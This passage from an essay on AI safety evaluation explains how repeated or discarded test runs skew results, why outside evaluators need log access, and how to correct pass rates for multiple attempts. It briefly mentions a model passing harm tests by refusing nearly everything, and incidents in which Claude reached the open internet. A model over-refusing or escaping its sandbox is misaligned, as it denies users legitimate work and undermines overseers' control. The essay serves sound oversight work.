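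Developers also have to define failure clearly before they see the results. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic asks grant applicants to state precisely what counts as a pass or a fail, and to count both harm and excessive refusal as failures. Counting excessive refusal matters in repeated testing because a developer who keeps training a model against a test that counts only harm can always pass by making the model refuse nearly everything.

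### Evaluators who can see the logs

Registration and reporting standards both rely on developers to report their attempts honestly. An outside evaluator with access to the records of every run could check these reports. In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to employees'. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun receiving this access and would publish its findings. Anthropic can't veto the team's publications but can require narrow redactions.

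These terms are stricter than the earlier ones, under which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. They based their review only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. They disclosed this, and also that Anthropic made no redactions and that their conclusions did not change during Anthropic's review. The disclosure is important because a vetoed review is much like a discarded run. If a company can suppress unfavourable reviews, the published ones may be skewed towards favourable findings, even if every reviewer is honest.

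When Anthropic revised a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) published separate reviews of the February and March versions, each with an appendix on how the two reviews differ. It did something similar for a later report on automated research, where METR (2026) recommends that readers use its original review because it covers the document as METR first received it. A developer could publish its failed safety tests in the same way, keeping the first result available and listing the changes beside it.

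Anthropic, at least, already seems to have the records that such an evaluator would need. The company's account of its cybersecurity incidents describes a search for cases in which Claude had reached the open internet. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, Anthropic discovered a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained the fourth incident. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial automated scan flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those and found no other case as serious.

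Counting how many times a company ran a release test is easy compared with this, as long as each run is labeled with the test, the model version and the date. The episode also supports the case for involving outsiders. Anthropic had good reason to make its first search complete, since it was about to publish the result, but it found the gap only when it had to assemble the records for somebody else.

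Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims that developers make. A claim about a release test would suit this approach well. The developer might state that it ran the test once, on the released version, with prompts that nobody had used in training. An evaluator with the logs could look for a second run, an aborted run, or a training file that contains the prompts, any of which would disprove the claim.

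Access doesn't guarantee any of this. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack the necessary access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. The logs also come from the developer, so an evaluator might never see a run on a system outside the agreed scope. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports for the American broadcaster NPR that the expansion of this work at Anthropic and OpenAI has raised questions about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science. Evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to soften their criticism. One of Anthropic's conditions is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, which addresses the most obvious conflict of interest but not subtler ones.

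### What a reader needs to correct a result

Suppose a developer reports 3 failures in 400 responses, which passes the certificate rule at a 2% limit. The table lists what a reader would need to know before accepting the stated 5% error rate and gives an example of how each fact could change the conclusion.

| What the developer should report | Example of how it changes the reading of "3 in 400" |
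|---|---|
| Number of runs on the released version | If this was the best of five runs, the error rate is 19%, not 4% |
| Number of versions tested, and what changed between them | If the developer planned to test ten versions, each may have at most 1 failure, so this one does not pass |
| Results set aside, with their counts and the reasons | Four discarded runs with 34 failures in total make the result 37 in 2,000, which does not pass |
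| Stopping rule | If the developer checked after every response with no maximum, a model at the limit was certain to pass eventually |
| Date on which the developer set the limit | If the limit was 1.5% when testing began, the rule allowed only 1 failure |

A reader needs to know why a developer repeated a test as well as how many times, because a developer can properly replace a run spoiled by a documented fault. If the developer repaired the model and tested the new version, the reader also needs to know whether it used the test prompts in the repair, since no correction for the number of attempts accounts for that.

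A reader without this information can still check how many attempts a result allows for. For each number of failures in 400, the next table gives the chance that a model exactly at the 2% limit would do at least that well in one run, and the largest number of attempts at which the result would still meet a 5% error rate for the whole campaign. The third column assumes the developer fixed a maximum number of attempts beforehand, and divides the 5% equally among them. The last column is for a campaign with no planned end, and uses the shrinking shares that Sun and colleagues propose.

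| Failures in 400 | Chance for a model at the limit | Attempts it can survive, maximum fixed beforehand | Attempts it can survive, no planned end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 161 | 9 |
| 1 | 0.28% | 17 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.3% | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 4.1% | 1 | none |

A result with no failures is therefore fairly reliable even if the developer doesn't disclose how many attempts it made, as long as it did not train on the prompts. Readers can rely on a narrow pass only if they trust the developer's word that it was the first and only attempt.
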